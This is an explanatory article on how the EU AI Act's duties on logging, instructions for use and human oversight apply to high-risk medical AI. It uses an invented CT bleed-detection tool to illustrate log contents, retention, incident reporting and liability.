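# Logging, transparency and understandable outputs in high-risk AI: how they serve human oversight, and the difficulties in clinical use

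## What the duties are and who bears them

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices and reserves its strictest product requirements for high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI in certain sensitive uses. A high-risk system must record events automatically while it runs, come with usable instructions, and give outputs that its users can interpret. These duties support human oversight, in which people watch the system in use and can disregard, correct or stop it.

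Most medical AI in Europe also falls under the older Medical Devices Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745, or MDR). How the two laws should fit together became a major legal dispute in 2026, and lawmakers have not settled it.

### Provider, deployer and overseer

For example, a hospital's emergency department might send patients with head injuries for a CT scan, which uses X-rays to produce cross-sections of the brain. The scans join a list that a radiologist works through. The hospital has bought software that analyses each new head scan, flags those with signs of bleeding inside the skull, and moves them up the list. The radiologist still reads every scan, but the software changes the order and therefore how long a patient with a bleed waits.

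When such software flags a scan wrongly, it takes up some of the radiologist's attention and pushes other patients down the list. A missed bleed is worse, because flagged scans move ahead of the scan that shows it, and a radiologist who has come to trust the software may read the unflagged scan with less suspicion.

The company that makes the software is its provider. Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up text of the current law). The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The overseer is the person the hospital assigns to human oversight, here the radiologist on duty. The Act places its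 duties on the provider and the hospital, while the radiologist's personal obligations come from professional rules and national law.

If a hospital's engineers retrain the bleed detector on local scans, the hospital may become the provider of the altered system. This happens if the retraining is a "substantial modification", meaning that the maker's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 25 as amended in 2026, the original maker must then cooperate, which can mean handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

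### Two routes to high-risk status

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including the MDR. An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment before sale. For medical devices, the third party is a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has designated. The MDR requires this assessment for nearly all devices above its lowest risk class, and software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally above that class. The bleed detector is therefore high-risk, as is most medical AI.

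Annex III instead lists uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring creditworthiness and triaging emergency healthcare patients. A program that ranks arriving emergency patients by urgency clearly fits the triage entry. The bleed detector is a less clear case because it ranks scans, but many of those scans belong to emergency patients, and the ranking affects who gets a diagnosis first. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary of parliamentary amendments for device makers, also notes that Annex III may cover some medical devices.

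The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It clarifies that the provider follows the MDR's assessment procedure where both annexes apply. Its provision on dates has no corresponding rule for this overlap, although the two annexes now take effect eight months apart.

The same amendment narrowed the term "safety component". It now excludes AI that solely serves user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, in aspects unrelated to safety, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety. A maker of worklist software could not use the "service efficiency" exclusion for the bleed detector, because the detector is a medical device in its own right. The definition matters for AI built into another product, such as a scanner module that speeds up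 image reconstruction. Even that module would count as a safety component if a fault in it could blur a bleed, since this would endanger the patient.

### What the four articles require

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record event logs automatically over its lifetime. Article 13 requires that the system be designed to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and that it come with instructions for use explaining its purpose, how well it performs and where it fails. Article 14 requires that the system be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including by overriding or stopping it. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system's operation, and keep the logs under their control.

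Articles 12 to 14 bind the provider, and Article 26 binds the hospital. Together they imply that information should allow the user to understand an output and therefore to intervene, and that records should allow someone to check afterwards what happened and correct the system.

Calcium deposits in the brain, for example, look bright on a CT scan, as fresh blood does. Suppose the instructions warn that the software sometimes confuses the two. The software flags a scan, and the radiologist, aware of the warning, recognises the bright spot as calcium and dismisses the flag. The log records the flag, the software version and the time. If the provider later compares flags with the radiologists' final reports, it may find that these errors are more common in older patients, and it can then adjust the software or make the warning more specific.

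Each of these steps can fail even when the provider and the hospital have done much of what the articles require. A radiologist may never read a warning buried in the manual, or may understand the system's weakness but have too little time to act on it with thirty scans waiting. If the log records the flag but the radiologist's verdict is stored in another system, nobody can tell from the log alone that the two disagreed. A bleed that the system misses is even harder to catch, because the radiologist has no flag to question. The Act regulates the conditions for oversight, but none of the four articles sets a rate at which overseers must catch errors.

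### When the duties start to apply

None of these four articles binds the maker or user of a bleed detector yet. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because product law already covers them |
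| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses, including emergency patient triage |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies under product law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for Annex I products, including most medical AI |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of older systems intended for use by public authorities |

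Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on sale or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the European Union's amending law, this exemption applies to the type and model. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may therefore keep selling units of the same model without additional requirements or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

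A hospital could therefore buy a bleed detector in 2029 that never had to meet Articles 12 to 14. The hospital's own duties under Article 26 would not apply either, because the exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers.

An update can end such an exemption. A recital of the original Act equates a significant design change with a substantial modification, so a small software repair would leave the exemption intact, but retraining the model might end it. That may give some makers a reason to hold back improvements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in 2030 regardless of updates. Many European hospitals are publicly owned, but the Act does not define "public authority", and whether a public hospital counts as one is open to interpretation.

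### Why late standards delayed the law

The Act's requirements are general. Article 12 requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, but a software engineer needs to know which events to record, in how much detail and in what form. Harmonised standards, which the European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply these details. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a provider who follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start from the assumption that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

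Providers don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but if none exists, they must prove compliance some other way. The maker of the bleed detector would then have to argue from first principles that its logs suffice, and a notified body would have to judge that argument without agreed criteria. Two notified bodies might well reach different conclusions about the same design.

According to the recitals of the amending regulation, a main reason for the postponement was that the standards, the official guidance and the national authorities that would supervise the rules were all late. Lawmakers concluded that keeping to August 2026 would have raised compliance costs too much. They also required the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer meet the AI Act and the law governing its own products together, which is what device makers most need. The Commission must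 make that request "without undue delay", but the amendment sets no deadline for the standards themselves. The new application dates are fixed and will hold even if the standards are late again.

### The dispute over medical devices

The MDR is listed in Section A of Annex I, so the AI Act's requirements apply directly to the products it covers, alongside the MDR itself. The dispute is over whether it should stay there or move to Section B. If it moved, nearly all of the Act would no longer apply directly to those products, and its requirements would apply only through the MDR.

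Manufacturers want medical devices to come under Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, a statement by their trade association, MedTech Europe, gives the example of AI-assisted pathology software that detects cancer. The MDR already requires its maker to demonstrate clinical validity, monitor the product after sale and manage its safety throughout its life. The association says a separate procedure for the AI component would repeat that work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". It also argues that the risk to patients from glucose monitors that use AI is inseparable from the device, so one framework should manage that risk.

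The procedural complaint is weaker than it sounds, because Article 43 makes the AI requirements part of the MDR assessment instead of adding a separate one. Other articles let manufacturers build AI-specific risks into their existing risk and quality management systems. Section A mostly adds substantive requirements. The amending regulation's recitals list the risks in question: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency. The MDR has detailed rules on instructions and errors of use, but no general duty of automatic logging and no article on human oversight of AI. A bleed detector could pass a sound clinical evaluation and still leave no usable record of which scans it flagged. Manufacturers can fairly answer that working with two laws that use different terms takes time, even where the requirements agree, and that notified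 bodies will need a further designation to apply both.

Parliament sided with the industry on 26 March 2026, voting by a large majority to move the device laws to Section B. A commentator quoted by Medical Device Network welcomed the idea but thought it unclear when, or whether, it would happen. According to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, the Council, which represents the member states, wanted both sets of requirements to continue in parallel, and its position prevailed in the negotiations that ended in May. Machinery makers did get the move to Section B.

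The new Article 2(13) is a compromise for device makers. It lets the Commission limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for Annex I products if the product law already provides equal or higher protection on the point concerned and the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must name the systems, the duties and the extent of each limitation in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either of them extends the period.

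Instructions for use seem a natural candidate for this power because the MDR regulates them at length, but logging seems a poor one. The Commission cannot use the power to relieve hospitals of their duties under Article 26, because that article lies outside the listed range.

How far the AI Act should apply to medical devices is now being considered in the revision of the MDR. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the device laws, COM(2025) 1023, to reduce regulatory burdens on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a law firm's note on the May agreement, describes the proposal as making the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. Governments were broadly receptive. According to the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic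 devices* (2026), a progress report from June, several supported limiting the AI Act's application to devices, though some wanted to strengthen the proposed powers to write AI requirements into device law.

The revision has moved quickly since then but is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely retains the Commission's proposal. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for December; in June the target had been early 2027. On 8 December the member states adopted their common position. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a press release issued the same day by the German association of testing organisations, welcomed parts of it but warned of safety gaps from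 fewer independent checks and lower requirements for AI. The association's members make their living from testing, so it has a stake in the outcome, as the manufacturers do. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text.

Judging by the treatment of machinery, that text may leave out Article 26. When lawmakers moved machinery to Section B, they ordered the Commission to carry the AI Act's requirements on logs, transparency and human oversight into machinery law, along with several other provider duties, but not Article 26. If medical devices follow the same pattern, a hospital could receive a bleed detector with logs and an explanation of its limits, but have no duty under the AI Act to assign a trained person to oversee it, unless the software also counts as emergency triage under Annex III.

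## What logs record and what they are used for

The bleed detector can write a log entry when it receives a scan, when it analyses it and when it moves it up the list. Months later, those entries may be the only way for an engineer, a regulator or a court to find out why a particular patient waited. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, the provider decides most of what the entries contain.

### What Article 12 requires

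The European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its AI Act help desk, reproduces the article's three short paragraphs in full. The first requires that the system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. This is a design requirement, so a detector that can log satisfies it even if a hospital technician has switched logging off. The provider can require the hospital to keep logging on by saying so in the instructions, which Article 26 obliges the hospital to follow. The word "lifetime" applies to the ability to log, so the detector must still be able to log in its ninth year of service, but nobody has to keep the entries from its first year until then.

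Paragraph 2 requires that the system be able to record events relevant to three tasks, to ensure a level of traceability appropriate to its intended purpose.

One use of logs is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification. The Act takes its notion of risk from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it could harm people more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. Every bleed detector misses some bleeds, and the provider states an expected accuracy before sale. The log should help someone notice when errors or crashes exceed what the provider led users to expect, or when the system is no longer the one the notified body assessed, for example because an engineer has installed a retrained model.

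The log must also support post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs after sale. The German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen gives the example of a hospital that ranks emergency patients with AI and learns from its logs that performance drops during busy night shifts. The example omits that someone must first match the log entries with the patients' eventual diagnoses to detect the drop.

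Finally, the log must help the deployer monitor the system's operation. A hospital can do some of this with the log alone. Suppose the detector has flagged about 12% of head scans every month, and the rate falls to 4% in the week after the radiology department replaces a scanner. The hospital can see that something may be wrong without knowing any patient's diagnosis, and it can call the provider before anyone has found a missed bleed.

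Only paragraph 3 lists specific items to record, and it applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The logs of these systems must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

No such list exists for the bleed detector or any other high-risk system. For these systems, Article 12 does not mention a score, a software version, a reference to the input or the name of the person who looked at the output. Copying the biometric list would serve patients badly, because the only inputs it covers are those that led to a match. A detector that logged this way would record only the scans it flagged, so the log would not include scans where it missed a bleed.

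There is a good case for the article's open wording, because a program that ranks job applicants and one that reads CT scans have few events in common, and a long statutory list would force some providers to collect personal data they don't need. But a provider can also read the article as requiring very little. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks, one of which is to ensure that tamper-evident logs capture the system's actions and decisions. It classes this check as a control, meaning a check on processes and documents, rather than as an empirical test. A test would reveal more, for example by having an engineer reconstruct what the software did with a randomly chosen scan from four months ago.

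### A log entry for one CT scan

Consider an invented case. A 71-year-old woman who has fallen at home arrives at the emergency department at night and has a head scan. The detector gives each scan a score between 0 and 1 and flags it if the score reaches a set threshold. It does not flag hers. The scan stays in its place on the list, and two and a half hours later the radiologist opens it and sees a thin layer of blood between the brain and its outer covering. The next morning the department wants to know what went wrong. A useful log entry might look like this:

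| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Scan received 02:14:07, result sent 02:15:31 | Was the result available before the radiologist opened the scan? | Nobody can separate slow software from a late reading |
| Input reference | Coded study number, image series 3, 160 of 160 images | Which images did the software analyse? | Nobody can rerun the analysis or match it to the radiologist's report |
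| Software version | 3.2.1 | Was this the version the notified body assessed? | Errors from before and after an update become mixed |
| Threshold | 0.50 | What score did a scan need for a flag that night? | Nobody can tell a weak model from an unsuitable setting |
| Score | 0.41 | How close did the scan come to a flag? | A near miss looks the same as a complete failure to detect the bleed |
| Flag | No | What did the software send to the reading list? | Nobody knows what the radiologist had in front of them |
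| Error state | None | Did the analysis run to the end? | A failed analysis looks like a negative result |

The department can establish from this entry that the software received the whole series, finished in 84 seconds and scored the scan just below the threshold. Suppose that entries from the spring show a threshold of 0.35, at which the detector would have flagged the scan. The department would then need to find out who raised the threshold, why, and whether the instructions allowed it. For this, it needs a log with a separate entry for each change of settings.

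Logging the score, the threshold and the flag makes it possible to catch faults that occur after the model produces its score, even though the flag can be worked out from the other two. A score of 0.83 with a threshold of 0.50 and no flag, for example, would mean that the model detected the bleed but the software failed to act on the result, a fault that retraining the model would not fix.

The error state matters most when the result is negative. If the hospital network drops half the images, the detector may analyse the rest and return a low score. The radiologist then sees an unflagged scan, just as they would if the series were complete and the detector had found nothing. An investigator will probably blame the model if the log contains only the low score. An "incomplete series" entry will lead them to check the network instead.

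Scores are also worth keeping for scans that nobody complains about. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 head scans in a quarter, and the radiologists' final reports identify bleeds in 100 of them. With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flagged 88 of the bleeds and 45 scans without one. Using the logged scores, the provider calculates that a threshold of 0.35 would have flagged 94 of the bleeds and 110 scans without one. The lower threshold would have caught six more bleeds but added 65 false flags, and the share of flags that were correct would have fallen from 66% to 46%. The hospital can then decide whether its radiologists can handle the extra interruptions. A log that records only flags cannot support this calculation, because it does not show how far below the threshold the missed bleeds scored.

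### How logs differ from other records

The log entry for the woman's scan does not show that she had a bleed, because the software never had that information. Three other kinds of record cover what the log leaves out.

The provider writes the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keeps it up to date. Article 11 and Annex IV of the Act require it to describe the system's design, training data, testing and expected performance, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator can learn from it how often version 3.2.1 missed thin bleeds in testing, and therefore whether the provider already knew about this kind of error, but it contains nothing about the woman.

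The patient record is the clinicians' account of the patient and her care, and it includes the radiologist's report. National law governs how long hospitals keep it; in Germany, the period is generally ten years after treatment ends. The provider or hospital can check the software's output against the diagnosis in the record, although the record may not mention the software.

A security audit trail records who logged in and who opened or changed which data. It is meant to detect misuse, but here it might show that the radiologist opened the scan at 04:47, or that someone used a technician's account to change the threshold in June. It overlaps somewhat with the AI log, since both might record a suspected attack on the AI system.

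The department needs all four to explain the delay. It can connect them only if the input reference in the log leads to the right patient and the clocks match. If the detector's clock runs five minutes ahead of the reading list's, events around a quick reading may appear in reverse order. The hospital's IT staff have to make these systems work together, which is often difficult.

### How the draft standards fill the gap

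Two standards in preparation, the European prEN 18229-1 and the international ISO/IEC 24970, give providers more detailed guidance than Article 12 does. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) writes that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one refers to it. The European standard also adds an annex that links its clauses to the Act, and the presumption of conformity depends on that link.

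*AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft of prEN 18229-1 that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) put out for comment in May 2026, begins by defining an event as a change of state or circumstances. The definition expressly includes an expected change that does not occur. Under the draft, if the scanner sends a scan to the bleed detector and the software returns no result, the provider can treat the missing result as an event to log.

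The draft then groups the events to log by their purpose, following paragraph 2 of Article 12:

- events that help in analysing hazardous situations
- events that may indicate a substantial modification
- events for post-market monitoring
- events that help the deployer monitor the system's operation

For the bleed detector, an incomplete scan could belong to the first group, and a new model version could belong to the second. The scores could serve the third group, and a change in the weekly share of flagged scans could serve the fourth.

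How much a provider must log depends on how serious the hazardous situations are. If the possible harm is irreversible, CEN would require the provider to ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Untreated bleeding can destroy brain tissue permanently, so this rule would apply to the detector.

In the context of Article 12, the draft defines traceability as the ability of a provider or authority to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than a hospital might want, because a log could meet the definition without recording the score. Such a log would show that version 3.2.1 analysed an adult head scan, as intended, but it would not help the department understand the missed bleed. The information for that would have to come from the events logged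 for post-market and deployer monitoring.

A further clause covers continual reassessment of which events to log. The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, explains that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. For example, a provider might discover after a year that the detector does badly when patients move during the scan. It would then be worth logging a measure of image blur, which nobody had thought of at the design stage.

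In the international draft, a log entry can consist of a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data themselves, and a severity level. In the CT example, the score, threshold and flag would be data, while an incomplete series would have its own event code and perhaps a high severity level. The draft also sorts the triggers for logging into three groups: normal operation, such as a user request or a software error; automated monitoring, such as the detection of unusual inputs or declining performance; and human oversight. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview from the German association of electrical engineers, entries about errors must cover the error and how the system handled it, including retries, fallbacks and whether it notified the user.

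An annex to ISO/IEC 24970 contains an information model, a sample data structure that providers can adapt. The annex is informative, meaning that providers don't have to follow it to comply with the standard. Two makers of bleed detectors could therefore both comply and still produce logs in different formats, and a hospital would have to convert one format to the other before comparing them.

The documentation duties in the ISO/IEC draft may matter more in practice than the list of fields. A provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which of them to log, and a notified body can examine that justification. If the maker of the detector has chosen to log only flagged scans, it will have to explain in writing how someone could investigate a missed bleed. A provider must also specify what the system does when something fails, for example when the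 log's memory fills up.

Neither standard is specific to medicine, so decisions about image series and thresholds will stay with the provider. The two are also not yet available as harmonised standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the European standards organisations adopted exceptional measures, such as skipping the final vote on a draft that does well in the comment stage, to have the key AI standards ready by the end of 2026. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out by then, and the others were still in development.

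The international version of ISO/IEC 24970 is further along and had reached its final draft by June 2026, as Smith reports. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards institute, already gives it the year 2026 in its title, while StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in a standards database, still labels it a final draft. The European editions are forecast to be published on 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for ISO/IEC 24970. If those dates hold, device makers will have about fourteen months with the finished texts before their duties start in August 2028, and providers of emergency triage software will have about six months before theirs. The presumption of conformity will start only once the Commission has cited the logging standard.

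### Who keeps the log and for how long

The Act divides the duty to keep automatically generated logs between the provider and the deployer. Article 19 requires the provider to keep them "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26(6) uses the same test for the deployer. The hospital holds the log if the bleed detector runs on a hospital server and sends nothing out, while the provider holds it if the detector runs in the provider's cloud. It is less clear who must keep the log when a hospital can view cloud logs through a web page but cannot export them, because the Act does not define "control". The hospital and the provider would benefit from settling this in the purchase contract.

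Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. The purpose may require longer for a system that reads brain scans, because some errors come to light late. A patient whose small bleed was missed may go home, get worse over several weeks and complain a year later. A hospital that deletes logs after six months would by then have no record of what the detector did.

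Other EU or national law can change the period, and the Act singles out data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, and a log that links to a patient's scan contains personal data. As datenschutz notizen argues, the Act's minimum gives organisations a clear justification for keeping logs for six months. A hospital that wants to keep them for five years has to justify the longer period by the system's purpose and the time harm takes to emerge. The retention rule for irreversible harm in the CEN draft would strengthen its argument.

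Article 21 requires a provider to give a competent authority access to logs on a reasoned request, but only to logs under the provider's control. The authority must treat what it obtains as confidential. No equally specific rule covers logs that a hospital holds, though Article 26 gives deployers a general duty to cooperate with authorities. An inspector investigating a detector that runs locally would therefore have to approach each hospital separately.

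### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that actively and systematically collects and analyses data on performance over the system's lifetime. A device maker may build the AI elements into its existing MDR monitoring plan. The data may come from deployers or other sources, but the Act does not give the provider a general right to the hospital's logs. Article 26(5) requires the hospital to monitor the system and inform the provider "where relevant", which is a much weaker duty than exporting logs every month. A provider whose software runs inside hospitals may therefore learn of the failures that someone reports but never receive data on the thousands of ordinary scans it would need to calculate a miss rate.

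Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

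Under Article 73(10), providers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations through the AI Act. They report physical harm through the MDR's own system, which has the same 15-day and 10-day limits, except that the 10-day limit also covers an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health. Unlike the AI Act, the MDR also covers malfunctions that might have led to serious harm but did not. The provider may therefore still have to file a report even if the woman with the missed bleed recovers fully because a nurse noticed that she was confused.

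The provider has to judge within days whether its software contributed to the harm, and the log is its quickest source of evidence. With the entry in the table, it could rule out a network fault and a wrong version in an afternoon. Both laws also forbid the provider from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless it informs the authorities first. A company that releases a new model every month therefore needs to keep a working copy of version 3.2.1 and the log entry that shows it was in use that night.

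Reports under the AI Act will probably be rarer for devices, and they will depend on evidence that the log doesn't contain. If the detector missed bleeds far more often in one ethnic group, this could breach EU rules against discrimination, although it is uncertain how authorities will apply the definition to medical software. To find the pattern, someone would have to combine thousands of log entries with diagnoses and patient characteristics from other systems, and would need a lawful basis for doing so.

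### Logs as evidence in liability claims

A patient who suffers harm may sue the company that made the software. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and the defect is usually the hardest to prove for someone who has never seen the software.

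Article 9 of the directive is meant to help injured people obtain evidence. Suppose the woman is left with a permanent disability and presents the court with the scan, an expert's opinion that the bleed was visible, and a record of when the radiologist opened the scan. If this makes her claim plausible, the court must be able to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets must be protected. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a file with two million lines.

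If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes under Article 10 that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. The claimant must still show that the defect caused her disability, but the court presumes this too if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.

Disclosing the log can also help the manufacturer. One missed bleed does not make a detector defective, because nobody is entitled to expect it to catch every bleed. The log might show that the system performed within its stated accuracy, or that the hospital had raised the threshold beyond the range in the instructions.

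The court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A recital of the directive gives the example of a product that cannot log its operation although the law requires it to. For the bleed detector, the logging requirement in Article 12 of the AI Act starts only in August 2028, and it will not apply to older models exempt from the Act. Until then, a patient cannot rely on Article 12 to argue that the absence of a log points to a defect.

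The disclosure rule is also less useful if the hospital holds the log. The manufacturer has to disclose only what is at its disposal, and the hospital is not normally a defendant under this directive unless it has substantially modified the product. National law determines whether the patient can obtain the log from the hospital. A proposed directive on AI liability would have let courts order disclosure from users of high-risk AI as well, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

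A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, but the AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. If the manufacturer lawfully deleted the entry in the seventh month, it has nothing left to disclose, and the presumption for failing to disclose may not apply. The court can still presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, but she would have to do so without the score, the threshold or the error state. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep logs for years if they trust their detector, but to delete them as soon as they can if they doubt it. The CEN draft's retention rule for irreversible harm would discourage early deletion if the final standard keeps the rule and manufacturers choose to follow it.

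## What instructions for use must tell the deployer

The department investigating the missed bleed knows from the log that the detector's threshold was 0.50 that night. It has to check the instructions for use to find out whether the provider allows that setting. The instructions should also have told the hospital, before the first scan, how often the detector misses a bleed and in which patients it performs worst. Article 13 of the AI Act sets their minimum content. The hospital has to follow the instructions, so their wording determines some of its duties.

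### What the MDR already covers

Medical device makers wrote instructions for use long before the AI Act. Annex I of the MDR requires a label that identifies the device and its manufacturer. It also requires instructions that state the intended purpose, the patients and users the device is meant for, its performance, the remaining risks, any special training users need, and the minimum hardware and IT security the device needs. A manufacturer with a website must also publish the safety and performance information there.

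A hospital should read the rest of the instructions in light of the intended purpose, because a performance figure holds only for the patients and scans the device is meant for. *How AI should be used in radiology*, a 2024 study of the purpose statements of commercial products, quotes the MDR's definition of intended purpose, which covers "promotional or sales materials" as well as the label and instructions. Claiming in a brochure that the detector "rules out" bleeds could therefore widen the purpose for which the manufacturer needs evidence. The study also notes that the definition does not list what a purpose statement should contain, so manufacturers have to gather these elements from other parts of the MDR.

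### The items in Article 13(3)

The table follows the list in the European Commission's *Article 13*, a help-desk page with the current legal text. The entries for the bleed detector are invented.

| Item in Article 13(3) | What the provider might write | Do MDR instructions already cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Company address and support line | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Prioritises head CT scans of adults, taken without contrast dye, for a radiologist to read; not for ruling out a bleed | Yes |
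| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | Share of bleeds found at a threshold of 0.50; lower if the patient moved | Partly: performance, but without a list of metrics |
| Circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse | Staff may treat an unflagged scan as normal | Yes for health and safety, not for fundamental rights |
| Ability to provide information that explains an output | Marks the suspicious area on the image | No specific rule |
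| Performance for particular groups | Results by age, sex and previous brain surgery | Partly: patient groups, but not results for each |
| Input data and data sets | Slices no thicker than 5 mm; training scans from six hospitals | Partly: technical conditions of use |
| Information for interpreting the output | A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a bleed | Partly |
| Changes planned at the first assessment | Yearly retraining within stated limits | No |
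| Human oversight measures | A radiologist reads every scan; how to dismiss a flag | Partly: training and warnings |
| Hardware, lifetime and maintenance | Server requirements; monthly test with a reference scan | Largely |
| How to collect, store and interpret logs | Export procedure and list of error codes | No |

If the Commission uses its power to limit overlapping duties, it would find this easy for the duties in the first two rows and hard for those in the row on planned changes.

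The provider must state the accuracy that the hospital can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The hospital can later compare its own results with the stated accuracy. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, note that radiology software typically loses accuracy on scanners, scanning procedures and patients that differ from those in its training data. A hospital whose scanners are a different make from those at the six training hospitals would want to know this before buying the software.

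Foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that the provider can predict from ordinary human behaviour. With the bleed detector, a junior doctor on a busy night might see no flag on a scan and send the patient home before the radiologist has read it. Because this is easy to foresee, the provider can't dismiss it as the hospital's mistake and has to describe the risk in the instructions.

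Results for particular groups can reveal weaknesses that don't show in an overall figure. Suppose that in the provider's tests the detector found the bleed in 950 of 1,000 scans, or 95%. Of the 1,000 scans, 100 came from patients with previous brain surgery, whose scans are harder to read, and the detector found only 80 of those bleeds. It found 870 of the other 900, or almost 97%. Staff on a neurosurgical ward who knew only the overall figure would expect the detector to miss one bleed in twenty, but it would miss one in five among patients who had already had brain surgery.

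The Act requires results for specific groups only "when appropriate". The provider decides first whether they are, and the notified body can disagree. A provider that never tested its system separately on patients with previous surgery has no result to report, and its instructions may look the same as those of a provider that did and found no difference. A "not tested" entry would be useful, but Article 13 does not expressly require one.

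Planned changes are those the provider describes and has assessed before the first sale. Under Article 43, such a change does not count as a substantial modification. The provider could, for example, announce that it will retrain the detector every year and release a new version only if that version finds at least 93% of bleeds in a fixed test set. The hospital would then know that the software's behaviour may change and how much worse it may get.

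The entry on human oversight can shift work to the hospital. If the instructions require a radiologist to read every unflagged scan within an hour, the hospital has to organise that, including at night. Such a condition also protects the provider, because courts take a product's instructions into account when they assess whether it is defective. A hospital should therefore compare the oversight measures with its staff rota before it signs the contract.

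Article 13 requires a description of the mechanisms the system includes for handling logs. It does not require the provider to build an export function, so the description could be short and unhelpful. The department investigating the missed bleed would need to know at least where the log is, what each error code means, and how to match a coded study number to a patient.

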